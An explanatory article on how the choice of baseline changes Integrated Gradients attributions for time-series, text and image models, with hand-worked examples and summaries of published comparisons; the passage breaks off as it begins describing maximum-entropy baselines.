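# How the choice of baseline changes Integrated Gradients on time series and text

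## What does Integrated Gradients compute, and where does the baseline enter?

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a neural network by assigning a number, called an attribution, to each part of the input, such as a pixel, a sensor reading or a word. The attribution measures how much that part raised or lowered the model's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image classifiers, text models and a chemistry model. Others have since applied it to heart recordings, air pressure on a wing section and language models.

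When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, often without noticing, with what would have happened without that cause. Integrated Gradients (IG) makes a similar comparison, but the user must specify the alternative as a second input, called the baseline, which is meant to represent the absence of information. The baseline might be a black image for a photograph or a row of zeros for a time series. IG takes the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, and divides that difference among the parts of the input. Because the trained network does not determine the baseline, two people can apply IG correctly to the same prediction of the same model and get different attributions.

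### Gradients and saturation

If a linear model computes 3x₁ + 2x₂, its coefficients show how much the output changes per unit change in each feature. A deep network has no such coefficients for its inputs, but its gradient gives a slope for each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Early explanation methods used the gradient at the input directly, sometimes after multiplying each slope by the feature's value.

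A gradient measures only how the output changes near the input, so it can miss a feature that the output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no importance, although the output depends only on x. This is called saturation, meaning that the output has levelled off before the feature reaches its actual value.

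Real networks saturate too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had measured this a year earlier in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). They took thirty random ImageNet photographs, scaled each one from black up to full brightness, and recorded the output of GoogleNet, a 22-layer image classifier. For all thirty, the score of the winning class levelled off as the image brightened, in most cases at about a fifth of full brightness. Saturation can make gradients misleading as an explanation. In one photograph, the network recognised a reflex camera with a score of 0.994, yet the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those regions raised the score slightly, to 0.997, so they were not needed for the classification.

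IG addresses this by using slopes from many points between the baseline and the input, including points where the output is still rising. This only partly solves the problem. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) measured the contributions of the steep and flat parts of the path separately in a later image classifier, Inception-v3. It found that the full attribution more closely resembled the contribution from the flat part, which was also noisier. This can happen because large contributions from individual features can cancel out, leaving the output flat.

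### The formula and its two factors

Let x be the input, x′ the baseline, and F the single output that needs explaining, for instance the score of the predicted class. The points x′ + α(x − x′) form a straight line that leaves the baseline at α = 0 and reaches the input at α = 1. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The first factor is the difference between feature i's input value and its baseline value. The second is the average gradient along the path, since an integral over an interval of length one is an average. In the saturated example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the difference is 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is ½. The attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

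The baseline affects both factors. The first depends only on feature i's own baseline value, while the second can depend on every feature's baseline value, because together these values determine the line along which the method computes the slopes.

The product of these two factors follows from the chain rule. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, set out the derivation in a few lines before applying the method to electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. As α increases, feature i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The output therefore changes at the rate

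dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

with the slopes taken at the current point of the line. Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives the total change, F(x) − F(x′). On the right, the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ does not depend on α and comes out of the integral, so each term of the sum is exactly IGᵢ. Hence

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness. ReLU networks have kinks where the slope is undefined, but the proof only needs slopes at almost every point of the path. This condition can fail in contrived cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), where the whole path runs along the kink and IG is undefined. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over dozens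 or hundreds of points, which introduces a small numerical error.

The derivation requires only that the line start at x′, so completeness holds for any baseline, including a black image or random noise. For a given baseline, completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the input features.

### From one list of features to time series and text

The features need not be pixels. In a time series with several channels, each channel's value at each time step is a feature. Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, trained a network to detect saw cuts in a beam from the air pressure on a wing section attached to it. Each sample covers 1.5 seconds and contains readings from 37 sensors at 150 time steps, so IG returns 5,550 attributions, and the baseline also has 5,550 values.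 To see which sensors mattered, they summed each sensor's attributions over time. Summing over the sensors instead would show which moments mattered. Either way, the totals still add up to F(x) − F(x′), because the sums only group the same terms.

Text needs an extra step because a language model receives a sentence as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token starts as an index in a vocabulary list. The arithmetic in IG doesn't work on indices, because halfway between word 40 and word 900 is word 470, which has nothing to do with either. But the model's first layer replaces each index with an embedding, a vector of numbers, and a straight line between two embeddings makes mathematical sense even if the points along it correspond to no word. *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial for the widely used attribution library Captum, applies IG to the embeddings of a small network that judges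 film reviews. The network's word vectors have 100 dimensions, so a seven-token review has 700 attributions. Each token's score is the sum of its 100 values. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes the same summation as standard, usually with the embedding of the padding token (the filler that brings short texts up to length) as the baseline.

Summing a token's attributions across dimensions lets positive and negative values cancel, so a token with a score near zero may have large attributions on individual dimensions. The token scores also satisfy completeness only if they aren't processed further. The Captum tutorial rescales them before display. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, first computes signed token scores that sum to the output difference, then converts them to shares of the total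 absolute value to compare the image with the text. After such a step, the scores express relative size and no longer sum to the output difference. A reader who sees only the coloured sentence can't see the cancellation or the rescaling.

IG can also be applied to a model's inner layers. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) study a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked text over many passes instead of writing from left to right. They apply IG to the activations of one inner layer at a chosen pass. The baseline is that layer's activations when the prompt is masked and the text generated so far is kept. IG gives one value per position and hidden dimension, and they sum over the hidden dimensions to get one score per token. The token scores add up to the model's support for its own completion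 with the prompt present, minus its support with the prompt masked.

The user has to specify x′, but many never do. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page, the library substitutes zero for every input value when the caller gives no baseline, so leaving the argument blank still selects a particular comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the all-zeros vector as the reference point in many gradient implementations, and Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, call zero the typical choice for time series. With x′ = 0, the line between baseline and input consists of scaled-down copies of the input, which have the same shape as the original series but a smaller amplitude.

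### Two time steps, four baselines

How much can the choice matter? A model small enough to work out by hand gives the answer. Suppose a model reads two time steps and multiplies them:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

At the input (2, 3) the output is 6. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁. Take a baseline (a, b). Along the straight line x₂ rises evenly from b to 3, so the average slope for x₁ is (b + 3)/2, and in the same way the average slope for x₂ is (a + 2)/2. The attributions are

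IG₁ = (2 − a) × (b + 3)/2

IG₂ = (3 − b) × (a + 2)/2

Here are four baselines, with each attribution written as difference times average gradient.

| Baseline | Output there | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 × 1.5 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 6 |

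The model, input, prediction and output at the baseline are the same in every row, and completeness holds exactly because nothing is approximated. Changing only the baseline still changes the attributions. The two time steps share the credit equally in the first row, the second step gets all of it in the third, and the first step gets all of it in the fourth. Any baseline of the form (a, 0) has output 0 and gives x₁ a credit of 3(2 − a)/2, so a suitable a can produce any split. For example, the baseline (4, 0) gives the first time step −3 and the second 9, which makes the first step count as evidence against the output.

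All the rows are correct, and they differ because each describes a change from a different starting point. When the starting point is (2, 0), the first time step already has its final value and only the second one changes, so it is fair to credit the second with the change in the output.

### A feature at its baseline value

The zeros in the last two rows come from the first factor, the difference between the input and the baseline. If a feature has the same value in both, its attribution is zero, however the model uses it. In the product model, x₁ gets zero attribution against the baseline (2, 0), even though setting x₁ to zero would make the output zero.

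*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical model, trained on health records, that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. The model predicts a high risk for a patient whose blood sugar is 0, a level that would be fatal. If a doctor runs IG with the usual all-zeros baseline, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero because that value equals the baseline. For the same reason, IG gives no importance to the black parts of a killer whale in an image when the baseline is black. In a time series, a sensor might fail and read a constant zero. If the model raises an alarm because of that flat line, IG with a zero baseline attributes none of the alarm to those readings.

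It is sometimes useful that IG gives zero attribution to features that match the baseline. Captum's film-review tutorial adds filler tokens to the end of short reviews and uses a baseline made of the same tokens, so those positions correctly score exactly zero. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the inventors of IG knew of this effect and considered it part of what a baseline means, since an absent feature should earn no credit. This works when the baseline value represents absence, but not when that value carries information of its own, as a blood sugar of 0 does.

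### A different path meets different gradients

Between the first two rows of the table, the second time step's attribution rises from 3 to 4.5, although its baseline value stays at 0 and it travels the same distance, 3. Only the baseline value of the other time step changed. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is larger on average along the path because it now starts at 1 instead of 0.

A result of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn helps to see where the extra 1.5 comes from. They show that when a function is a product of differences from the baseline, IG divides its value among the features in proportion to their exponents, so two features that each appear once get half each. Rewrite the model around the baseline (1, 0):

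x₁x₂ = (x₁ − 1)x₂ + x₂

At the input both terms equal 3. The first is a joint effect, which IG splits equally between the two time steps, 1.5 each. The second involves only x₂, which receives all of it. The attributions are therefore 1.5 for x₁ and 4.5 for x₂, as in the table. With a baseline of (0, 0) there is no second term, and the whole 6 counts as a joint effect. Moving the baseline therefore changes how much of the output counts as a joint effect and how much as the effect of a single feature.

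This second cause therefore requires interaction between features. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, every attribution depends only on that feature's own baseline value. Sequence models seldom have this form. The effect of "good" in a review depends on whether "not" comes before it, and a network that detects a rhythm in a signal has to relate one time step to the next.

Changing the path between the same two endpoints can also change the attributions. Suppose the path starts at (0, 0), raises x₁ to 2 while x₂ stays at 0, and then raises x₂ to 3. The slope for x₁ is zero during the first leg, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets all 6, the same split that the baseline (2, 0) gave with a straight line. Any method that accumulates gradients along a path between two inputs is a path attribution method, and all such methods satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues defended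 the straight line on grounds of symmetry, which requires two features to get equal attributions if they play interchangeable roles and their values are equal to each other in both the input and the baseline. They claimed that only the straight line guarantees this. Later authors found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument by also requiring that attributions not depend on the units of measurement.

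These results constrain the path but not the baseline where it starts. The condition on units illustrates this. IG gives the same attributions for a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, provided that the baseline is converted along with the input. A default baseline of zero is not converted, so it represents the freezing point of water when the input is in Celsius and about −18 °C when the input is in Fahrenheit.

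### What the original paper asked of a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues advised that the model's output at the baseline should be close to zero and that the baseline should convey a complete absence of signal.

The first requirement, that F(x′) be about zero, makes the attributions easier to read. They then sum to approximately the output itself, so one can speak of dividing up the prediction without mentioning the baseline each time. In the product model, this requirement barely narrows the choice of baseline. All four baselines in the table have an output of exactly zero, as does every other point where either time step is zero. The requirement constrains the attributions' total, which completeness already sets to the difference between the two outputs, but not how that total is divided between the time steps.

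Sundararajan and colleagues also saw that a low output was not enough, but for a different reason. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, then use it as the baseline for explaining a picture of an elephant. This baseline would meet the first demand, but traces of the microscope picture could appear in the explanation. The second demand is meant to ensure that everything the attributions show comes from the input.

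The requirement that a baseline represent an absence of signal rules out some choices. In the table, (2, 0) and (0, 3) each copy a value from the input being explained, and hardly anyone would call that an absence of signal. But running the model cannot show whether a baseline meets the requirement, and more than one baseline can meet it. For images, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" accepts both a black image and random noise, and prefers black partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, it recommends an embedding of all zeros while acknowledging that this is not a valid input. Getnet and colleagues reject an all-zero baseline for ECGs because no heart, healthy or ill, produces a recording in which every sample is zero. They use a recording of a person at rest instead.

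The same doubt applies to the product model. The baseline (0, 0), which gives the two time steps equal credit, seems natural only if 0 means "nothing happened". If the numbers came from a sensor that idles at 1 for the first step and at 0 for the second, the quiet state would be (1, 0), and using it as the baseline would give the second time step three times the credit of the first. Neither the formula nor the trained model contains that fact about the sensor. Sarpong and Commey conclude from similar cases that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, and that authors should report those assumptions along with the numbers. For the first row of the table, the full statement would be that x₁ contributed 3 relative to (0, 0) along a straight line, and readers would still need to know what a zero meant in the data.

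## What do zero, noise and blurred baselines treat as missing?

Most people who use IG choose from a few common baselines: zero or another constant, the average of the data, random noise, a blurred copy of the input, or the point farthest from the input. Each baseline supplies a value to stand in for an absent feature, and so defines what absence means for that feature, which the literature calls missingness. Many of these baselines come from image classification, where researchers first compared them, and several change their meaning when the input is a time series.

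For example, a model that adds up the seven readings 1, 2, 3, 10, 5, 6, 7 outputs 34. The readings rise by one at each step, except for a spike at the fourth. The model's gradient with respect to each reading is always 1, so each attribution is the reading minus its baseline value.

| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 34 |
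| Training mean, here 5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Three-point moving average, ends unchanged | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Farthest value in the range 0 to 11 | −10 | −9 | −8 | 10 | −6 | 6 | 7 | −10 |

The model treats all seven readings alike, so the rows differ only because of the baseline values. In a real network, the gradients along the path would also change with the baseline.

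### Zero and other constants

A constant baseline sets every feature to the same number. For a photograph this is usually zero, a black image, on the assumption that no light means no information. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) notes that features far from the constant may get too much credit and features close to it too little, even if they matter to the decision. A black baseline therefore favors bright pixels over dark ones.

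Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, looked for this bias in ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions. When the corruption altered brightness or saturation, IG with a black baseline missed dark parts of the object, such as the hull of a boat. They argue that this bias against dark pixels comes from the baseline and not from the network. They support this with example pictures but don't measure how often it happens.

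In a time series in its original units, zero may mean no current, no rain or no movement, in which case a zero baseline represents an absence. But many pipelines standardise the data before training by subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and zero then represents the average signal. If a heart-rate channel has a mean of 70 beats per minute and a standard deviation of 10, the zero baseline represents a constant 70 beats per minute, and a reading of 70 gets no attribution. A baseline representing no heartbeat would have to be (0 − 70)/10 = −7.

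How much this matters depends on the signal. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained a network to tell 70 patients with depression from 70 healthy people using electroencephalograms (EEGs), 19-electrode recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They standardised each channel but still described the zero baseline as complete signal absence. That is nearly right for these EEGs, because they had already filtered out everything slower than 0.1 cycles per second, including any constant offset, so the mean voltage should be close to zero. The same description would be wrong for a heart rate or a room temperature, which vary around a value well above zero.

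### The mean

The mean baseline sets each feature to its average over the training data, as if its value were unknown and we guessed a typical one. On standardised data, it is the same as the zero baseline. It is biased against values near the mean. In the table, the reading of 5 gets zero attribution because it equals the mean, and the readings 1, 2 and 3 get negative attributions because they fall below it.

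The average of many real inputs may not resemble any of them. Averaging heart recordings that start at different points of the beat gives a nearly flat line, because the peaks of one recording fall on the quiet stretches of another. Aligning the beats first gives a smoothed heartbeat. Both are "the mean", but Integrated Gradients explains the whole heartbeat when the baseline is the flat line, and only the patient's deviation from the average beat when the baseline is the smoothed heartbeat.

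On images, the mean has done better than black in at least one direct test. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran IG on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18 and changed only the baseline. Their score combines an insertion test, where adding the highest-ranked pixels first should restore the prediction quickly, and a deletion test, where removing them first should destroy it quickly. The combined score was 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with the mean of each colour channel and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

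### Uniform and Gaussian noise

A uniform baseline draws each value at random from the valid range, so it treats a missing feature as equally likely to have had any value in that range. This is fairly harmless for pixels, because their intensities spread over most of the range and middle grey is an unremarkable value. Many other quantities cluster at one end of their range. If card payments run from 0 to 10,000 euros but nearly all are below 100, a uniform baseline averages 5,000, and IG explains an ordinary payment of 50 as a drop of 4,950 from that average.

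The term "Gaussian baseline" refers to two constructions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds Gaussian noise to the input, x′ = x + ε, with values truncated to the valid pixel range. Without truncation, the difference x − x′ is −ε, which does not depend on the input. A linear model with weight w then gives the attribution −wε, which is as likely to be negative as positive and averages to zero over many draws. Other studies draw the baseline from a fixed distribution, independent of the input. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) clip standard normal values to the pixel range of −1 to 1, which sets about a third of them to −1 or 1.

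Even with a fixed distribution, a single draw is a poor guide to the sign of an attribution. Take a linear model with weight 1 and a standardised feature with the value 0.5. With the mean as the baseline, the attribution is +0.5. With one draw z from a standard normal distribution as the baseline, it is 0.5 − z, which is negative when z exceeds 0.5, about 31% of the time. For a feature value of 2, this happens only about 2% of the time, so sign errors mostly affect readings near the average, where most readings are. If the readings themselves follow a standard normal distribution, one draw gives the wrong sign to a quarter of them. Averaging over many draws reduces this scatter but takes more computation.

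Šarčević and Frid chose a Gaussian-noise baseline with the mean and variance of their time-series training data because noise preserves the range of values but not their order in time. This baseline keeps the signal's typical size and treats its rhythm as missing.

The noise baseline also adds frequencies that the recordings barely contain. At the EEGs' rate of 200 samples per second, independent random draws spread their power evenly from 0 to 100 cycles per second, but the filter applied to the recordings cut off at 40. About 60% of the noise's power therefore lies at frequencies that were nearly absent from the training data, which makes the baseline out-of-distribution, or unlike the data the model learned from. Choi and colleagues describe a related frequency bias on images. With a noise baseline and a noisy photograph, adjacent pixels of the same object got erratically different scores.

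Šarčević and Frid report that the ranking of the electrodes stayed reasonably stable when they changed the baseline. It is not entirely clear which baselines they compared, because they describe the alternative to zero as Gaussian noise in their methods section and as a local baseline specific to each subject in their results section. Either way, the stable ranking is little evidence of how the baseline affects individual moments in the signal, because they averaged absolute attributions over time, segments and patients before ranking the electrodes. In a linear model with standardised channels, such an average is roughly the typical size of an electrode's weights times its typical distance from the baseline, and that distance is about the same for every electrode. The rankings could therefore agree even if the time steps within each electrode got quite different scores under each baseline.

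Noise has nevertheless done well in image tests. Kavak and Wachinger compared one clipped Gaussian draw with a black baseline on three photograph collections and two classifiers, using the same number of integration steps. The average deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.127 with noise and 0.264 with black. The average insertion score, where higher is better, was 0.347 with noise and 0.277 with black. The black baseline gave visibly poor results on dark objects such as a ski mask.

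In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which tests a variant of IG, the advantage of noise depends on the model and the score. On one score, where higher is better, Gaussian noise was the best baseline for the image model EVA-02 (0.904 against 0.891 for zero) but the worst for a ResNet (0.655 against 0.661). Even for EVA-02, switching from zero to noise cut the overlap between the attribution map and the marked object from 0.132 to 0.032.

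### Blurred copies

A blurred baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. This matches an everyday idea of missing information, since people can't make out what a heavily blurred photograph shows. Blurring removes detail but keeps broad areas of colour, so only the detail counts as missing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that this baseline therefore favours edges and fine texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when blurred.

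Choi and colleagues describe two more problems with blurred baselines. If the photograph is already blurred, the baseline is almost identical to it, and in their examples of this IG showed no meaningful features. If the network was trained partly on blurred pictures, it may be as confident about the baseline as about the original, which leaves almost no difference in output to explain.

For a time series, the counterpart of a blurred baseline is a moving average. At the five interior points of the example series, the three-point averages are 2, 5, 6, 7 and 6. Subtracting them from the readings leaves 0, −2, 4, −2 and 0. The difference is 4 at the spike and −2 at each of its neighbours, because the spike raises their averages. It is 0 where the window contains only the steady trend.

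A symmetric moving average leaves any straight line unchanged, because (t − 1 + t + t + 1)/3 = t. A steady rise therefore equals its own blurred baseline and gets zero attribution, however steep it is and however much the model relies on it. If a network predicts machine failure from a slow rise in temperature, IG with this baseline would attribute the prediction to the small fluctuations around the rise and not to the rise itself.

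The width of the blurring window determines which patterns the baseline removes. A rhythm of 10 cycles per second in an EEG sampled 200 times per second repeats every 20 samples. A 20-sample moving average removes it completely, so the full rhythm appears in the difference between input and baseline. A three-sample average preserves about 97% of its amplitude, so the rhythm almost vanishes from the attributions. As the window approaches the length of the series, the blurred baseline approaches the series' mean, and slow trends receive attribution again.

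### Maximum distance

The maximum-distance baseline sets each feature to whichever end of its valid range is farther away. Every feature then differs from its baseline value by at least half the range, so none is ignored for matching the baseline, as happens with constant baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* constructs it for this purpose but criticizes it because it resembles a two-tone photographic negative of the original image, and so contains a great deal of information about that image.

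Applied to a time series, the recipe produces a square wave that is high wherever the signal is in the lower half of its range. The wave still shows every moment at which the signal crosses the middle of that range. In a heart recording, it could preserve the timing of the beats, which makes it an odd way to represent missing information if the model is looking for an irregular rhythm.

Another problem appears in the last row of the table, where the readings 5 and 6 differ by only 1 but get attributions of −6 and 6, because the middle of the range, 5.5, falls between them. If one outlier elsewhere in the data stretched the range to 13, the middle would move to 6.5 and the attribution of the reading 6 would change from 6 to −7.

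### Where the recommendations conflict

That article tested baselines on 1,000 photographs by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the score of the correct class fell. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training images did better than most alternatives. Blurring also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The article does not name a best baseline.

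In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on five tabular datasets, including motion-sensor summaries, card transactions and spam. They used IG and three other attribution methods, replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise, and measured the drop in the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Constant, blurred and Gaussian baselines did well, as did a sample of training records. Uniform noise and maximum distance baselines often did little or no better than a random control.

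They suggest that uniform noise fails on tables because its values lie outside the real data. The payment example above fits that explanation, which would also account for the better result on pixels. A sensor channel with rare extremes resembles the payments more than it resembles a photograph, so the result on tables is probably the better guide for it.

Their result for blurring, however, hardly transfers to time series. Columns in a table have no natural neighbours, so Haug and colleagues averaged the blurred baseline over 1,000 random orders of the columns. This pulls each value towards the average of all the others, which probably explains why the blurred and constant baselines performed almost identically.

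An all-zeros baseline did badly in a particle physics study. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network on simulated collisions to separate a hypothetical heavy quark, the signal, from ten known processes, the background. They give three reasons against using zeros. Some features cannot be 0; for others, such as an angle, 0 is a specific measurement rather than a missing one; and no physical event corresponds to a row of zeros. They instead computed IG for 5,000 signal events, using each of about 200 background events as a baseline, and averaged the results.

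To compare the rankings, they retrained the network on only the top few features from each. With fewer than about 15 features, the ranking from the background baselines gave higher accuracy than the ranking from the zero baseline. This supports using the background baselines to select features, but it is weaker evidence about the original network, because a retrained network may use the features differently. The comparison also changed two things at once, since the background baselines were real events instead of zeros and there were 200 of them instead of one. An ablation test on the original network, which is more direct, showed no clear pattern.

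The good result for a constant baseline in Haug and colleagues may not contradict the poor result for zero in Bardhan and colleagues. Haug and colleagues standardised their continuous features, so a constant of zero would equal each feature's mean, whereas the objections from particle physics concern zero as a physical quantity.

Papers also disagree on whether a baseline has to look like real data. Bardhan and colleagues require it, and Haug and colleagues interpret their results as supporting that view. But in Kavak and Wachinger's image tests, IG with a single noise baseline, which doesn't look like a photograph, had a better deletion score than IG averaged over training images (0.127 against 0.174), though a worse insertion score (0.347 against 0.372). *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the existing fill-in values it tested for deletion and insertion tests either remove information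 or keep the images realistic, but not both. IG baselines involve the same trade-off. A flat line removes the heartbeat from a heart recording but isn't realistic, and a real recording used as the baseline still contains a heartbeat.

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes, for a model with two classes, a baseline on the decision boundary, where the model gives each class a probability of one half. The baseline should also lie within the data and be the closest such point to the input. The paper's algorithm starts from an example and moves it towards randomly chosen examples of whichever class the model currently considers less likely, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches one half.

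This contradicts the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues that the output at the baseline should be near zero. The conflict is partly due to the number of classes. With a thousand classes, the score for "elephant" can be near zero even when the model favors no class. With two classes, a probability near zero for one means near certainty about the other, so the neutral value is one half.

Requiring the closest point on the boundary is more questionable. Morasso and colleagues argue that it keeps the path from crossing the boundary several times and makes the attributions positive. In their experiments on synthetic data, it gives positive values where more distant baselines give mixed signs. For a linear model, however, the positive signs follow from the geometry. The shortest path to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so each attribution is proportional to the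 squared weight, and the relative sizes of the attributions don't depend on the input's values.

Suppose the summing model raises an alarm when the total exceeds 20. The closest boundary point to the example series is 2 lower at every reading, so each of the seven readings, including the spike, gets an attribution of 2. With the moving average as the baseline, the spike got 4 and the trend got nothing. Bardhan and colleagues would start from series that raise no alarm and measure how this series differs from them, whereas the boundary baseline measures the smallest change that would bring the total down to the threshold.

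## Does averaging over baselines or learning one remove the choice?

The two main ways to avoid picking a single baseline by hand are to average the attributions over many baselines, as Bardhan and colleagues did with their background events, and to use an algorithm that computes a baseline from the trained model. Both make the result depend less on one arbitrary input, but the user still has to decide which inputs to average over or what property the computed baseline should have.

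### Averaging over many baselines

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which averages IG over baselines from a distribution D, usually the training data:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

Here E stands for the average over baselines x′ from D and over positions α spread evenly between 0 and 1. The integral in IG is an average over α, so one can estimate both averages together. For each draw, one picks a random training example as x′ and a random point on the line from x′ to the input x, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by x − x′. The average of many draws estimates the attribution.

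Each draw requires one gradient computation, while running IG in full for every baseline requires more. In *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, Lelièvre and Chen (2024) used 32 baselines with 32 steps each, or 1,024 gradients per input, to study models of brain activity and handwritten digits.

Completeness still holds, but the attributions now sum to the output minus the mean output over the baselines:

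Σᵢ EGᵢ = F(x) − E[F(x′)]

If a model's alarm score is 0.9 for one recording and averages 0.2 over the training recordings, the attributions divide up the 0.7 difference. With a finite number of samples, they add up to 0.7 only approximately. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, expected gradients approached the required total more slowly than ordinary IG with the same number of samples.

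In the earlier linear example, with a weight of 1, a feature value of 0.5 and standard normal baselines, the attribution from one draw has a standard deviation of 1, and the average of n draws has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Averaging 100 draws therefore cuts the standard deviation to 0.1 and the chance of a wrong sign from about 31% to less than one in a million. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.01 would take 10,000 draws.

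Erion and colleagues found that drawing one sample per training example was enough when they used attributions in a training objective, because the errors average out over many training steps. This doesn't apply to explaining a single prediction, and they used 100 samples for their example images.

In the linear model, averaging over sampled baselines only approaches 0.5, which a single mean baseline gives exactly. Averaging gives a different result from the mean baseline only if the model is nonlinear.

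The evidence that averaging over baselines improves attributions is modest. Erion and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 scores based on keeping or removing the highest-ranked features. Expected gradients, which averages over baselines, beat IG on 17 of them. The paper reports a p-value of 0.00007, but this assumes the 18 scores are independent, although they come from the same data. The margins were small, for example 3.73 against 3.67 on a score where a random ranking got 0.03.

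Results on photographs are mixed. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) scored both methods on six ImageNet classifiers. Expected gradients had the better deletion score on all six but the better insertion score on only three. The paper used only eight baselines per image, which would leave a spread of 0.35 in the linear example, so a larger sample might do better.

### Choosing a distribution instead of an input

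*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* acknowledges that the user of expected gradients has to choose a distribution instead of a baseline. The model that multiplies two time steps shows how much this choice can matter. The input is again (2, 3), with output 6. In each row of the table, the listed baselines are equally likely, and each time step is 0 in half of them and 2 in the other half.

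| Baselines | Mean output | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (2, 2) | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| (0, 2) and (2, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| All four | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The three distributions are identical at each individual time step and differ only in how the two values occur together. That difference is enough to change the two attributions and their sum. Using whole training recordings as baselines preserves the relation between time steps, as in the first row, where the values rise and fall together. Drawing each time step from a different recording destroys that relation and gives something like the last row.

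*CREsted* models enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that regulate genes, and averages over baselines made by randomly shuffling the sequence being explained. Each baseline has the same letters in a different order, so only the order is treated as missing. The paper's formula averages the gradients without multiplying them by x − x′, so the scores need not satisfy completeness.

The user also has to decide whose data to use as baselines. Suppose a linear risk model adds one point for each beat per minute of heart rate, and its training data is half healthy people, who average 70, and half ill people, who average 100. For a patient at 80, the heart rate gets an attribution of +10 if the baselines are the healthy people, and −5 if they are the whole training set, which averages 85. Both numbers are correct, but a doctor who wants to know why the model flagged this patient probably needs the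 comparison with healthy people.

### Baselines at which the model is undecided

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, proposes using the input about which the model is least certain. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely. The baseline is

x′ = argmax H(softmax(f(x)))

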